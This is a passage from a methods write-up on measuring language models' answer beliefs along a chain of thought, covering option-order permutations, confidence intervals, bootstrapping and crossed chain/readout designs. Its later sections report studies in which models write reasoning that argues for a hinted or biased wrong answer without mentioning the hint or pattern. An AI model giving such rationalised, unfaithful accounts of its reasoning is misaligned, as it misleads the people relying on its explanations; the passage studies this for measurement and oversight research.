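The additive assumption on the log-odds scale is also only an approximation. If it held exactly, averaging log probabilities over rotations would have cancelled the position bias and left almost no differences, but Huang and colleagues still found some. Judging by their results, the assumption works tolerably with four options and much less well on MMLU-Pro.

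The mean probability is also useful because it is what the model would give an answer on average if the options were in random order. In the example, the mean for 76 is 0.611. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of average, which it calls a permutation mixture. Its experiments concern the order of examples and evidence in a prompt, but the mathematics also applies to answer options.

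They score predictions by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct outcome. They prove that the expected loss from a single random ordering equals the loss of the averaged prediction plus an amount that is never negative. If 76 is right, the two orderings have losses of 0.049 and 1.313, which average 0.681. The mean probability of 0.611 has a loss of 0.493, so averaging lowers the expected loss by 0.188.

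Averaging log-odds also never does worse than the average single ordering, so this result doesn't favour mean probabilities over mean log-odds. In the example, averaging log-odds gives a loss of 0.313 if 76 is right and 1.313 if 75 is right. Averaging probabilities gives losses of 0.493 and 0.944, so the loss is lower when the model leans towards the wrong answer.

Chlon and colleagues also average only over orderings that preserve the task, which rules out moving an option such as "all of the above".

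With log-odds, a single extreme readout can outweigh all the others. Suppose 76 gets 0.90 under three rotations and 0.0001 under the fourth, and 75 gets the rest each time. The mean probability of 76 is 0.675, but averaging the logarithms gives 0.34, which makes 75 the leading answer. Chlon and colleagues limit extreme values in some of their tests by mixing each prediction with 1% of an even spread over the options, which here would raise the 0.34 to 0.53. When the two averages disagree this much, the separate trajectories are more informative than either average.

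### One chain per ordering or one for all

In step 3, a researcher can reorder the options either before the model writes its chain or only at the readout, and the two designs measure different things.

If every ordering gets its own chain of thought, the average includes any effect of the order on the reasoning. Such effects can be large. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates position bias in four small models with and without a chain of thought. With reasoning, the estimate rose from 0.172 to 2.628 in Llama 3.1 8B and also grew in Ministral 3 and Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.305 to −1.141, reversing direction. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may rationalise a position bias instead of removing it. The models' choices also generally became more deterministic with reasoning, so a larger estimate alone doesn't show that the order decided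 more choices.

Separate chains make the average trajectory harder to read. The chains differ in length, so a depth of 50% may fall before the decisive step in one and after it in another. Suppose the probability of the answer 76 jumps from 0.25 to 0.95 in each of four chains, at depths of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average rises from 0.25 to 0.43, 0.60, 0.78 and then 0.95, which looks like gradual deliberation even though each chain changed in a single jump. Plotting each chain's curve separately shows the jumps, and so does aligning the chains at the sentence that first states the result.

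Reusing one chain avoids this problem because the text at each cut is the same for every ordering. It also takes much less compute, since the model writes one chain instead of one for each ordering. However, the average corrects only for the model's position preference at the readout. If listing 75 first led the model to stop at "100 minus 25 is 75", every readout of that chain will favour 75, and reordering the final list won't show that the original order was the cause.

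In their coin-flip task, Samanta and colleagues reordered the options only at the readout. The conversation contained messages such as "The flip was: heads", and the reply in the model's turns was always "Noted." For the second readout, they kept the conversation the same and changed one line of the instructions from "A = heads, B = tails" to "A = tails, B = heads". The swap did not contradict the evidence, because the letters did not appear in it.

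*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) similarly gives a model one set of paragraphs when it writes its reasoning and another when it answers. Changing the first set while holding the second fixed isolates the effect of the first. Researchers can vary the order of the options independently at each stage to find out whether a bias arose while the model was reasoning or when it answered.

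### Letters inside the chain

A model's reasoning usually includes the option letters. Suppose it writes "That makes 76, so B is right" when the options are ordered 75, 76, 22, 23. The researcher keeps this chain of reasoning and rotates the options for the readout, so that B stands for 75, then 23, then 22. In each rotation, the chain still gives 76 as the answer, but the letter it names now belongs to a different option.

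If the model repeats "B" every time, step 6 assigns its answer to a different content each time. All four contents then average 0.25, so the trajectory suggests that the model has no idea of the answer just after stating one. If the model follows the letter half the time and the content half the time, 76 averages 0.625. In both cases, confidence seems to collapse at the sentence that states the conclusion. The readouts also seem to show a preference for the letter B, although the model may only have been consistent with its own text.

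*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) creates this conflict on purpose. Partway through the reasoning, the test inserts a step that moves the content of each option to a neighbouring letter. A second language model then judges whether the first one corrected the discrepancy and kept the original letters, or adopted the new ones. Noticing the switch may be a good sign in a faithfulness test, but it makes the readout wrong in a reordering experiment, because a model that keeps the original letters uses "B" for 76, while the researcher records 75.

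The position of the new list also matters. Replacing the list at the top of the prompt leaves a chain that doesn't match the options above it. Adding a second list after the chain keeps the original context intact, but each letter then has two meanings, and the model may use either.

*STEP* asks for each step of the chain on its own line and excludes the final line, which gives the answer. This removes only the most obvious letter, because others can appear much earlier. Boppana and colleagues warn in the instructions for their monitor that models often review all the options early in their reasoning, so "A can't be right because ..." may come in the first few sentences.

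The most direct remedy is to replace every reference to a letter with the content of that option, so that "so B is right" becomes "so 76 is right". A simple search for capital letters would miss phrases such as "the second option" and "the last two", and it would wrongly change the "A" at the start of an ordinary sentence or the "C" in a chemical formula. Replacing a letter with a long option also lengthens the chain, so the researcher should choose the cut points by sentence before editing.

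Editing produces text that the model didn't write, which may alter its answers. The researcher can test for this by running the edited and unedited chains under the original ordering, where the letters are still correct. If the two trajectories differ, the editing itself has had an effect.

Alternatively, the model can write its chain before it sees any letters. The first prompt marks every option with a dash, and the letters appear only in the list at the readout. This removes the conflict, though the model can still refer to "the first option", and the order of the dashed list can still influence the reasoning. Leaving the options out of the first prompt removes that influence too, but it only works if the question can be answered without them. The question about the list from 25 to 100 can be, but one that asks which of several statements is true can't.

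## Confidence intervals over random orderings

An average over a random sample of orderings depends on which orderings are drawn. Suppose a researcher measures a model's belief in the answer 76 at one point in a chain, using twelve of the 24 orderings of four options, and gets an average probability of 0.55. Another twelve orderings might have given 0.49 or 0.60. A confidence interval is a range around the average that allows for this variation between samples.

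The true value here is the average over all 24 orderings. If many researchers each drew twelve orderings for the same question and chain and computed a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain that value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that people often misread a single interval as having a 95% probability of containing the true value.

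### One question at one depth

Call the probabilities of 76 under M randomly drawn orderings p₁ to p_M. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the mean, p̄ = (p₁ + … + p_M)/M.
2. Compute the standard deviation, s = √(Σ(p_m − p̄)²/(M − 1)), which measures how much the readouts differ from one another.
3. Divide it by √M to get the standard error, s/√M, which is the typical error of the mean.
4. Report p̄ ± t × s/√M.

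The multiplier t accounts for s being an estimate. For a 95% interval, it is 3.18 with four orderings, 2.20 with twelve and close to 1.96 with several hundred. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses 1.96 because benchmarks usually have many questions, but 1.96 would make an interval from twelve orderings too narrow.

With a mean of 0.55, a standard deviation of 0.20 and twelve orderings, the standard error is 0.20/√12 = 0.058. Multiplying by 2.20 gives 0.127, so the interval runs from 0.423 to 0.677.

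That calculation assumes an endless supply of orderings. Four options have only 24, and twelve different ones already make up half of them. When the researcher never draws the same ordering twice, the standard error shrinks by a factor of

√(1 − M/K!)

With 12 of the 24 orderings, the factor is 0.707 and the interval becomes 0.55 ± 0.090. With all 24, the factor is zero and no ordering error remains, because the average is the true value. The next table uses the same standard deviation for other sample sizes.

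| Orderings drawn, of 24 | Half-width, uncorrected | Half-width, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.182 |
| 12 | 0.127 | 0.090 |
| 18 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 0.084 | 0 |

With ten options, twelve orderings are a negligible share of the total, so the correction makes no visible difference. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) made a sensible compromise, running every ordering of questions with up to six answers and at most 5,000 orderings of longer ones. It ran no more than 50 for OpenAI's models, because OpenAI charged for each call. With a standard deviation of 0.20, 50 orderings of a long list would give an interval of about ±0.057, and 5,000 would give about ±0.006.

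The formula does not suit a single set of rotations, because the four rotations of a list are not a random sample. Much of the spread among them may come from a letter preference that cancels in their average, so s/√4 will often overstate the error. Some error remains, however. *Bits or permutations?* averaged a small model's probabilities over the rotations of the original list and, separately, over the rotations of the reversed list. The two averages gave different answers to 19% of questions, compared with 42% for single orderings from the two sets.

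A researcher can get a valid interval by drawing whole sets of rotations at random and treating each set's average as one observation. The 24 orderings of four options form six such sets. Suppose three sets average 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58. Their standard deviation is 0.03, t is 4.30 for three observations and the correction is √(1 − 3/6), so the interval is 0.55 ± 0.053. Three sets also take twelve readouts, but the interval is much narrower than the ±0.090 from twelve unrelated orderings because most of the position bias cancels within each set.

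As the number of orderings grows, the width of the confidence interval shrinks towards zero, while the standard deviation of the readouts stays around 0.20. A narrow interval therefore doesn't mean that the model's answers are steady, and the researcher should report both the interval and the standard deviation.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval of ±0.127 covers only the variation from the choice of orderings for one question and one chain. It doesn't include variation from using another question, another chain for the same question, or different wording in the instructions or in the text that forces an answer. Sampling more orderings can't reduce that variation.

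The size of the effect of prompt wording depends on the task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the variance (the squared standard error) of models' average scores on MMLU. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and prompt wording for only 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, which is a small difference but larger than many of the gaps between models near the top of a leaderboard.

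Whether the interval should account for the choice of questions depends on whether the claim is about the benchmark itself or about similar questions in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. It compares 22 models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. The intervals were wider for the population, and some pairs of models differed clearly on the fixed questions but not in the population.

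The same distinction applies to belief trajectories. To claim that the average probability of the correct answer rose halfway through the chain on these 198 questions, we need an interval that accounts only for variation across chains and orderings. The interval must also account for the choice of questions if we claim that models reason this way about graduate-level science.

### Questions, chains and orderings together

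Miller splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts, one from which questions are in the benchmark and one from random variation in the model's answers to the same question. A permuted trajectory has a third part. Suppose there are N questions, R chains for each question and M readout orderings for each chain. At a given depth, the squared standard error of the overall mean is

SE² = q²/N + c²/(NR) + o²/(NRM)

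where q is the standard deviation between questions, c the standard deviation between chains for the same question and o the standard deviation between orderings of the same chain. The table uses q = 0.30 and c = o = 0.20.

| Questions | Chains per question | Orderings per chain | Total readouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 400 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 1 | 24 | 2,400 | 0.036 |
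| 100 | 4 | 1 | 400 | 0.033 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.021 |

Going from one ordering to all 24 barely improves the estimate because the orderings affect only the last term, while adding questions reduces every term. Extra orderings take little compute when they reuse a chain, but after the first few they add little precision to an average over many questions. They matter much more for interpreting the trajectory of a single question.

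Messing's experiment on MMLU led to similar advice. After estimating the variance components in a pilot with 30 questions, Messing used the remaining budget on new questions until they ran out, then on new prompt wordings. Calling the model three times with the same question and wording instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. A small benchmark such as GPQA Diamond runs out of questions quickly, and more chains are then the best use of the remaining budget.

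Treating all the readouts as independent is a serious mistake. With 100 questions and 24 orderings each, the pooled standard deviation of the 2,400 readouts is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.41. Dividing it by √2,400 gives a standard error of 0.008, less than a quarter of the correct 0.036. Miller found the same kind of error in real data from a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The correct standard error there was 3.05 times the one calculated by assuming independence.

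The simplest way to avoid it is to average all the readouts for each question first. The standard error for the wider population of questions is then the standard deviation of those N averages divided by √N, with no need to estimate q, c and o separately. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes this kind of calculation for repeated answers to the same question.

Separating the components is still useful for planning an experiment or measuring the effect of order. The variance between readouts of the same chain estimates o². The variance between the averages of different chains for the same question estimates c² + o²/M, so subtracting o²/M gives an estimate of c². This requires at least two chains per question, because with only one, c² can't be distinguished from q².

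The same subtraction works when each ordering has several noisy answers. Suppose the average answers under different orderings have a variance of 0.010, while repeated answers under one ordering have a variance of 0.020. With five answers per ordering, chance contributes 0.020/5 = 0.004 to the variance of the averages, and the order accounts for the remaining 0.006. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this kind of correction in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* when they measured how much a model's stated confidence depended on the order of the options. They used four rotations and five answers for each.

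#### Two ways to underestimate the error

The formula assumes that the researcher draws new orderings for each question. If every question has its correct answer at option A, a letter preference shifts all the readouts in the same direction, and adding questions does not reduce that error. Suppose the shift varies across letters with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 400 questions and one shared letter, the standard error is √(0.021² + 0.05²) = 0.054 instead of 0.021. Messing's model has a similar error term for prompt wording, which shrinks with more wordings but not with more questions. In Messing's simulations, intervals that left out such shared terms missed the true value more often as the number of questions grew.

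Writing each chain at temperature 0 can also hide variation. Repeated chains then look almost identical, so c appears near zero, but the differences may have moved into q. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 at temperature 1 but rises to 1/4 at temperature 0, because each question's score becomes 0 or 1. Miller recommends repeating the answers at the original temperature. Using letter probabilities removes the noise at the readout without changing the temperature, though the chain before it still varies.

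### Comparing two depths

Suppose the average probability of the answer 76 is 0.40 halfway through a chain and 0.55 at the end, with a standard deviation of 0.20 at both depths. With twelve orderings, the intervals are 0.273 to 0.527 and 0.423 to 0.677. They overlap, but that alone is not enough to conclude that the rise could be chance.

But the two readouts used the same twelve orderings. An ordering that favours 76 halfway through may also favour it at the end, and that advantage cancels when the researcher subtracts one readout from the other. If r is the correlation between the readouts at the two depths, the standard deviation of the change is

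s_change = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the differences is √(0.04 + 0.04 − 0.072) = 0.089. Dividing by √12 and multiplying by 2.20 gives 0.057, so the interval for the change is 0.15 ± 0.057, which is clearly above zero. If the researcher treated the readouts as separate samples, the interval would be 0.15 ± 0.169, which includes zero.

How much pairing helps depends on the correlation:

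| Correlation between depths | Change, paired interval |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 ± 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 ± 0.127 |
| 0 | 0.15 ± 0.180 |
| −0.5 | 0.15 ± 0.220 |

A high correlation is plausible if the model favours the same letter throughout the chain. But in *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought*, the favoured letter could change from one sentence to the next, which would lower the correlation or even make it negative. It is therefore better to compute the change separately for each ordering and take the standard deviation of those changes, because this accounts for the actual correlation.

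To apply the same method to many questions, the researcher averages each question's change over its chains and orderings, then calculates the interval from the spread of those averages between questions. *Bits or permutations?* shows the benefit of pairing in a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, one with weights stored in 16 bits and the other in 6. Their accuracies were 67.4% and 68.3%, with intervals of 65.3% to 69.6% and 66.2% to 70.5%. Although these intervals mostly overlap, the paired difference was 0.9 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 1.5. The researchers did not conclude that 6 bits were better, because they had made many comparisons and the 6-bit version might have had a weaker preference for certain letters.

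Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a larger example from HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For two typical models with accuracies near 50%, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing and averaging over repeated answers reduce that to between 2 and 4 points. Wang also found that in paired comparisons, random variation in the answers usually causes more error than the choice of questions. Extra chains and orderings may therefore help more when measuring a change in belief than they did in the earlier table, which measured the level of belief.

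To show that a trajectory is flat, a researcher has to choose in advance a margin of change small enough to ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval falls within it. An interval that merely includes zero isn't enough. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) used a margin of 2 percentage points to test whether the order of the options affected accuracy on a law school admission test. A set of 1,037 questions was large enough for this, but a set of 77 was too small, since a single changed answer moves its score by 1.3 points.

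### Probabilities near 0 and 1

At the end of a chain, a model often gives its answer a probability close to 1, and the usual confidence interval can then extend above 1, the highest value a probability can take. Suppose four random orderings of a ten-option question give the correct answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.70. The mean is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the interval is 0.91 ± 0.22, or 0.69 to 1.13.

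One solution is to convert the readouts to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, compute the interval there and convert its endpoints back to probabilities. The four log-odds are 4.60, 3.89, 3.48 and 0.85. Their mean is 3.20 and the interval is 0.60 to 5.81, or 0.65 to 0.997 as probabilities. The central estimate is now 0.96 instead of 0.91 because the interval is for the average log-odds rather than the average probability.

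To keep the average probability as the target, the researcher can convert only the final mean and its standard error to log-odds. The standard error on that scale is approximately SE/(p̄(1 − p̄)), here 0.070/(0.91 × 0.09) = 0.86. Converted back to probabilities, the interval is 0.40 to 0.99, which is wide but appropriate for four readouts that include an outlier.

Counts cause the opposite problem, an interval that is too narrow. In the earlier example of letting the model finish its chain, all ten completions from a late point ended in 76. The usual standard error for a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is zero when p is 1, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%. Yet if the true share were 90%, all ten completions would still end in 76 about 35% of the time.

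Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for such cases. When all n results are the same, its lower end is n/(n + 1.96²), or 72% for ten completions. They also suggest a Bayesian interval that assumes at the start that every true share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which here gives 72% to 99.8%. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with smaller samples.

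These methods are for independent yes-or-no results. Applying the Wilson formula to 2,400 answers from 100 questions would repeat the mistake of treating answers to the same question as independent.

### Resampling whole questions

Many quantities have no simple formula for their standard error. Examples include the flip rate at a given depth and the depth at which the correct answer first takes the lead. The bootstrap handles them by imitating the draw of a new benchmark:

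1. Draw N questions at random from the N in the experiment, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, keep all its chains, orderings and depths together.
3. Recompute the quantity of interest from this new set.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that resampling whole questions, instead of individual rewordings of them, preserves the correlations between each question's readouts. Hanna and Feng used 10,000 resamples of the questions to compute intervals for their flip rates and for the differences between prompting methods. For paired differences, both conditions have to use the same resampled questions.

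Ok and colleagues resampled whole models rather than questions when they compared remedies, because their conclusions were about models in general. When several questions share a passage, the natural unit to resample is the passage. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found signs of dependence between questions in data on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, so even resampling by question may give intervals that are too narrow.

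The bootstrap cannot make up for a small sample either. In the opening example, resampling the question's twelve orderings would give an interval of about ±0.108. This is narrower than the ±0.127 from the t formula because the bootstrap does not account for uncertainty in the standard deviation. Bowyer and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often with small benchmarks. For an ordinary average over many questions, Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary because the formula gives nearly the same result.

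### Bands for a whole trajectory

Researchers often draw a trajectory with a separate 95% interval at each depth and join these pointwise intervals into a shaded band. The chance that the band contains the entire true curve is less than 95%. With eleven depths and independent errors, at least one interval would miss the true value 43% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹¹ = 0.43. Errors at neighbouring depths are usually correlated, so the actual rate is lower, though still above 5%.

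Pointwise intervals are fine for a claim about one depth chosen in advance. A claim about the whole curve, for example that belief never fell or that the largest jump came at 60%, needs a wider band. The simplest way to get one is to divide the 5% error rate equally among the eleven depths, so that each has a 99.5% interval. In the single-question example with twelve orderings, this raises the critical t value from 2.20 to 3.55 and the half-width from 0.127 to 0.205.

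Dividing the error among the depths gives a band that is wider than necessary when the depths are correlated. A bootstrap by question can give a narrower one. For each resampled curve, the researcher measures its distance from the original curve at every depth, in standard errors, and records the largest. The 95th percentile of these largest distances becomes the multiplier for the entire band. If it were 2.5 and the standard error were 0.036 at every depth, the band would be ±0.090, compared with ±0.071 for the pointwise intervals and ±0.102 for dividing the error among the depths.

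Comparing every pair of depths raises the same issue, because eleven depths make 55 pairs. At the usual 5% level, two or three pairs would differ significantly on average even if the true trajectory were flat. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) addresses the equivalent problem for six models tested on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, using paired comparisons and correcting for the number of comparisons.

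Separate intervals also provide little evidence about a trend. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy over eight steps of reasoning on 300 mathematics problems, with a bootstrap interval at each step. The gap went from 0.186 to 0.312. Zhao describes it as growing at every step, which would give a rank correlation of 1, but a test of the trend gave only 0.27, with a p-value of 0.45. The description and the test result can't both be right.

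Zhao attributes the weak result to having only eight points. Resampling the problems and fitting a trend to each resampled curve would make better use of the data. Even then, the end of each curve would cover fewer problems than the beginning, and probably harder ones, because short chains never reach the later steps. Measuring depth as a percentage of the chain avoids this by keeping every problem at every point.

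A smooth curve can also create false confidence. Wang points out that when researchers test a model on the same questions throughout its training, the curve can be smooth even though a different set of questions would have shifted it. Belief trajectories reuse the same questions at every depth, so their smoothness is not evidence that the confidence interval for the wider population of questions is narrow.

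### When no ordering is near the average

All these intervals describe an average, and sometimes the average is far from every readout. Suppose the model gives 76 a probability of 0.95 under six orderings and 0.15 under the other six. The mean is 0.55, as in the opening example, but the standard deviation is now 0.42, and the uncorrected interval, from 0.28 to 0.82, contains none of the twelve readouts.

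Collecting more orderings wouldn't help. If all 24 split in the same way, the average would be exactly 0.55 with no ordering error, even though the model never had a belief near that value. A large standard deviation is a warning sign, but it can result from either two separate groups or a wide, even spread. Plotting the orderings separately shows which. For a benchmark with too many questions to plot, the researcher can report the share of orderings in which the leading content has a probability above 0.5, and how many questions have readouts in two separate groups. Such a split may come from a letter preference or from reasoning that differed between orderings.

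## Telling position bias from deliberation

Readouts that agree across orderings can be as ambiguous as readouts that differ, because the model may have reached the answer through its reasoning or been able to give it from the start. To separate these cases, a researcher can compare readouts across orderings before and after the reasoning, and can also take readouts from each chain of reasoning with the options in a different order from the one used to generate it.

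### Four explanations

With pure position bias, the model picks a letter or position regardless of the options' content. With an early belief, it favours the content of one option before it writes anything and still favours it at the end. With deliberation, the content of its reasoning moves it towards an answer. With a justified preference, it first leans towards a letter or position, then writes reasoning that supports whichever option is there.

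The table gives invented probabilities of 76 for the question about the list from 25 to 100, under the four rotations of its options.

| Explanation | Before reasoning, 76 at A, B, C, D | Mean | After reasoning, 76 at A, B, C, D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure position bias | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Early belief | 0.90, 0.85, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0.95 | 0.96 |
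| Deliberation | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.97, 0.95, 0.95, 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Justified preference | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25 |

If a model chooses only by position, each option's probability averages exactly 1/K over a balanced set of orderings of K options, however strongly the model prefers some positions. With four options, 76 appears once in each position, so it receives each position's fixed probability once. Those probabilities add up to 1, so their average is 1/4.

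*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) uses this rule to test whether models can answer legal questions from the options alone, without seeing the question. It put the correct answer in each of four positions in turn for 400 items. If a model ignored the content, its four accuracies would add up to 1. Nova Pro's added up to 1.085, an average of 27.1%, which was not clearly above chance, although the model did prefer some positions. Claude Sonnet had the strongest position preference of the three models and still clearly beat chance. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and beat chance by the most. So a strong position preference doesn't mean that a model ignores the content.

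An average of 1/K for an answer doesn't prove position bias either, because a model that can't tell which answer is correct might give every answer a probability of 0.25 in every ordering. Averaging by letter distinguishes the two cases: the biased model in the table gives A an average of 0.85, while the other model gives it 0.25.

A model can choose the same letter every time and still be influenced by the content of the options. In the radiator example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Phi-3-mini answered A under all four rotations, yet its probability for the option "heat" averaged at least 0.36, well above the 0.25 that pure position bias would give.

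A model with an early belief should favour the same content in every ordering at depth 0. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for such beliefs in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each question had two options, in effect "yes" and "no". They trained linear probes on the last token before the chain of thought to predict which one the model would finally choose. They randomised which option was at A, so a probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for A or B.

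A probe's AUC is the chance that it scores a random example ending in "yes" higher than a random one ending in "no". Guessing gives 0.5. On questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour, the AUC was at least 0.988 for every model. On logical deduction, where reasoning generally raised accuracy most, it was only 0.69 to 0.88. The models seem to have settled on their answers before reasoning on the first two tasks, and to have worked out more of them during the chain of thought on logical deduction.

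Cox and colleagues also changed the answer in more than half of cases by shifting the activations along the probe's direction. But they applied the shift at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens. The result therefore shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model's state before the chain of thought had already determined it.

Pure position bias and a justified preference are harder to tell apart, because the average for 76 is 0.25 in both, before and after the reasoning. In the table, only the justified preference grows stronger, but pure position bias can also change from one sentence to the next, so this difference is not reliable.

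### Crossing two orders

The remedy is to vary the order in which the model writes its chain separately from the order at the readout. Suppose the question has only two options, 76 and 75. The model writes one chain with 76 first and another with 76 second, and the researcher reads out each chain under both orders, after replacing any letters in the text with contents. The probabilities of 76 are:

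| | 76 first at the readout | 76 second at the readout | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain written with 76 first | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Chain written with 76 second | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The effect of the chain is 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50, and the effect of the readout is 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10. An ordinary experiment reads out each chain only under its own order, so it would produce only the 0.90 and the 0.30. Their difference of 0.60 is the sum of the two effects, which can't be separated using those two numbers alone.

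Permuting only the readout would be more misleading. If the researcher reused the chain written with 76 first, every readout would be close to 0.85. With more options and many orderings, the confidence interval around that value could be very narrow. The interval would be valid for that one chain, but it would not reveal that the balanced mean is 0.60.

Effects that are equal in probability can differ in log-odds. The readout's effect is 0.10 in probability for both chains, but in log-odds it is 0.81 for the chain written with 76 first and 0.44 for the other. A researcher who claims that one chain is more sensitive to the readout order therefore has to say which scale the claim uses.

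One chain per order is also too few, because two chains written under the same order can reach different conclusions. If the standard deviation between such chains is 0.20, the chain effect has a standard error of √(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.28, and an effect of 0.50 could easily be due to chance. Ten chains per order reduce the standard error to 0.09. With four options, writing ten chains under each of four rotations gives 40 chains, and reading each one out under four rotations gives 160 readouts at each depth.

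The four explanations now predict three different patterns at the end of the chain:

| Explanation | Written first, read first | Written first, read second | Written second, read first | Written second, read second | Chain effect | Readout effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure position bias | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Justified preference | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
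| Early belief or deliberation | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.02 |

An early belief and deliberation look the same at the end of the chain, so the researcher needs readouts from earlier depths to tell them apart. Repeating the crossed readout along the chain also shows where the option order influenced it. The chain effect must be zero at depth 0, because there is no text yet. If the effect jumps at the sentence "100 minus 25 is 75" and never shrinks, the order probably affected whether the model stopped there.

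The same comparison could clarify a result from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, where all four models had position bias estimates that were larger in size when they reasoned. If reasoning rationalised the bias, most of the increase should appear as a chain effect. If the models only became more decisive when choosing a letter, the increase should appear at the readout.

### Experiments with hints

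Mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect on an outcome from its effect through something in between, which here is the chain of thought. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies this method to hints, such as a professor's opinion about the answer. Chains that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its effect. In some cases they did so by making the other options less likely, so a researcher who records only the favoured option could miss part of the effect.

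In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the crossed design. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a distilled reasoning model, MMLU questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. On 40 questions, the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each of these, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the chain after each sentence, and for each cut they put the text before it into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times.

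The model gave the hinted answer more often when the transplanted beginning was longer. The increase was usually gradual, which suggests the hint had influenced many small steps. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less common in chains written with a hint.

The researchers' choice of chains probably exaggerates the increase. All 40 had ended in the hinted answer, and a chain that ends in B for any reason tends to make B more likely when another prompt includes most of it. A fair comparison would transplant chains that reached the same answer without a hint. Researchers who study option order can avoid the problem by using every chain from each ordering, whatever its answer.

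### Reasoning in support of a preference

In the 2023 experiment that made justified preferences widely known, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the solved examples in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question and never mentioned the pattern. When the letter was wrong, they wrote detailed reasoning for the wrong answer.

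Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, the largest drop for any bias in the study. In their introduction, Barez and colleagues describe this number as the share of answers that reordering changed, but they later correctly describe it as a fall in accuracy. The two can differ widely, because an answer can change from one wrong option to another without lowering accuracy.

Both models are long out of date, and the examples created the preference, so the experiment doesn't show how often models justify preferences of their own. It also didn't cross the orders, so it doesn't show whether the models reasoned their way to the favoured option or chose its letter at the end regardless of what they had written. The chains did argue for the wrong options, though, so at least some of the effect had reached the reasoning.

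Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", without planted patterns. One answer must be yes and the other no, so a model that answers yes to both contradicts itself. A preference for the word "yes" or "no" here is analogous to a preference for an option letter.

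There were 4,834 pairs, and each model wrote ten chains for each question. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

1. Accuracy differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
2. The model leaned towards yes or no on that type of question, by at least 5% from an even split.
3. The question with lower accuracy had a correct answer that went against this leaning.

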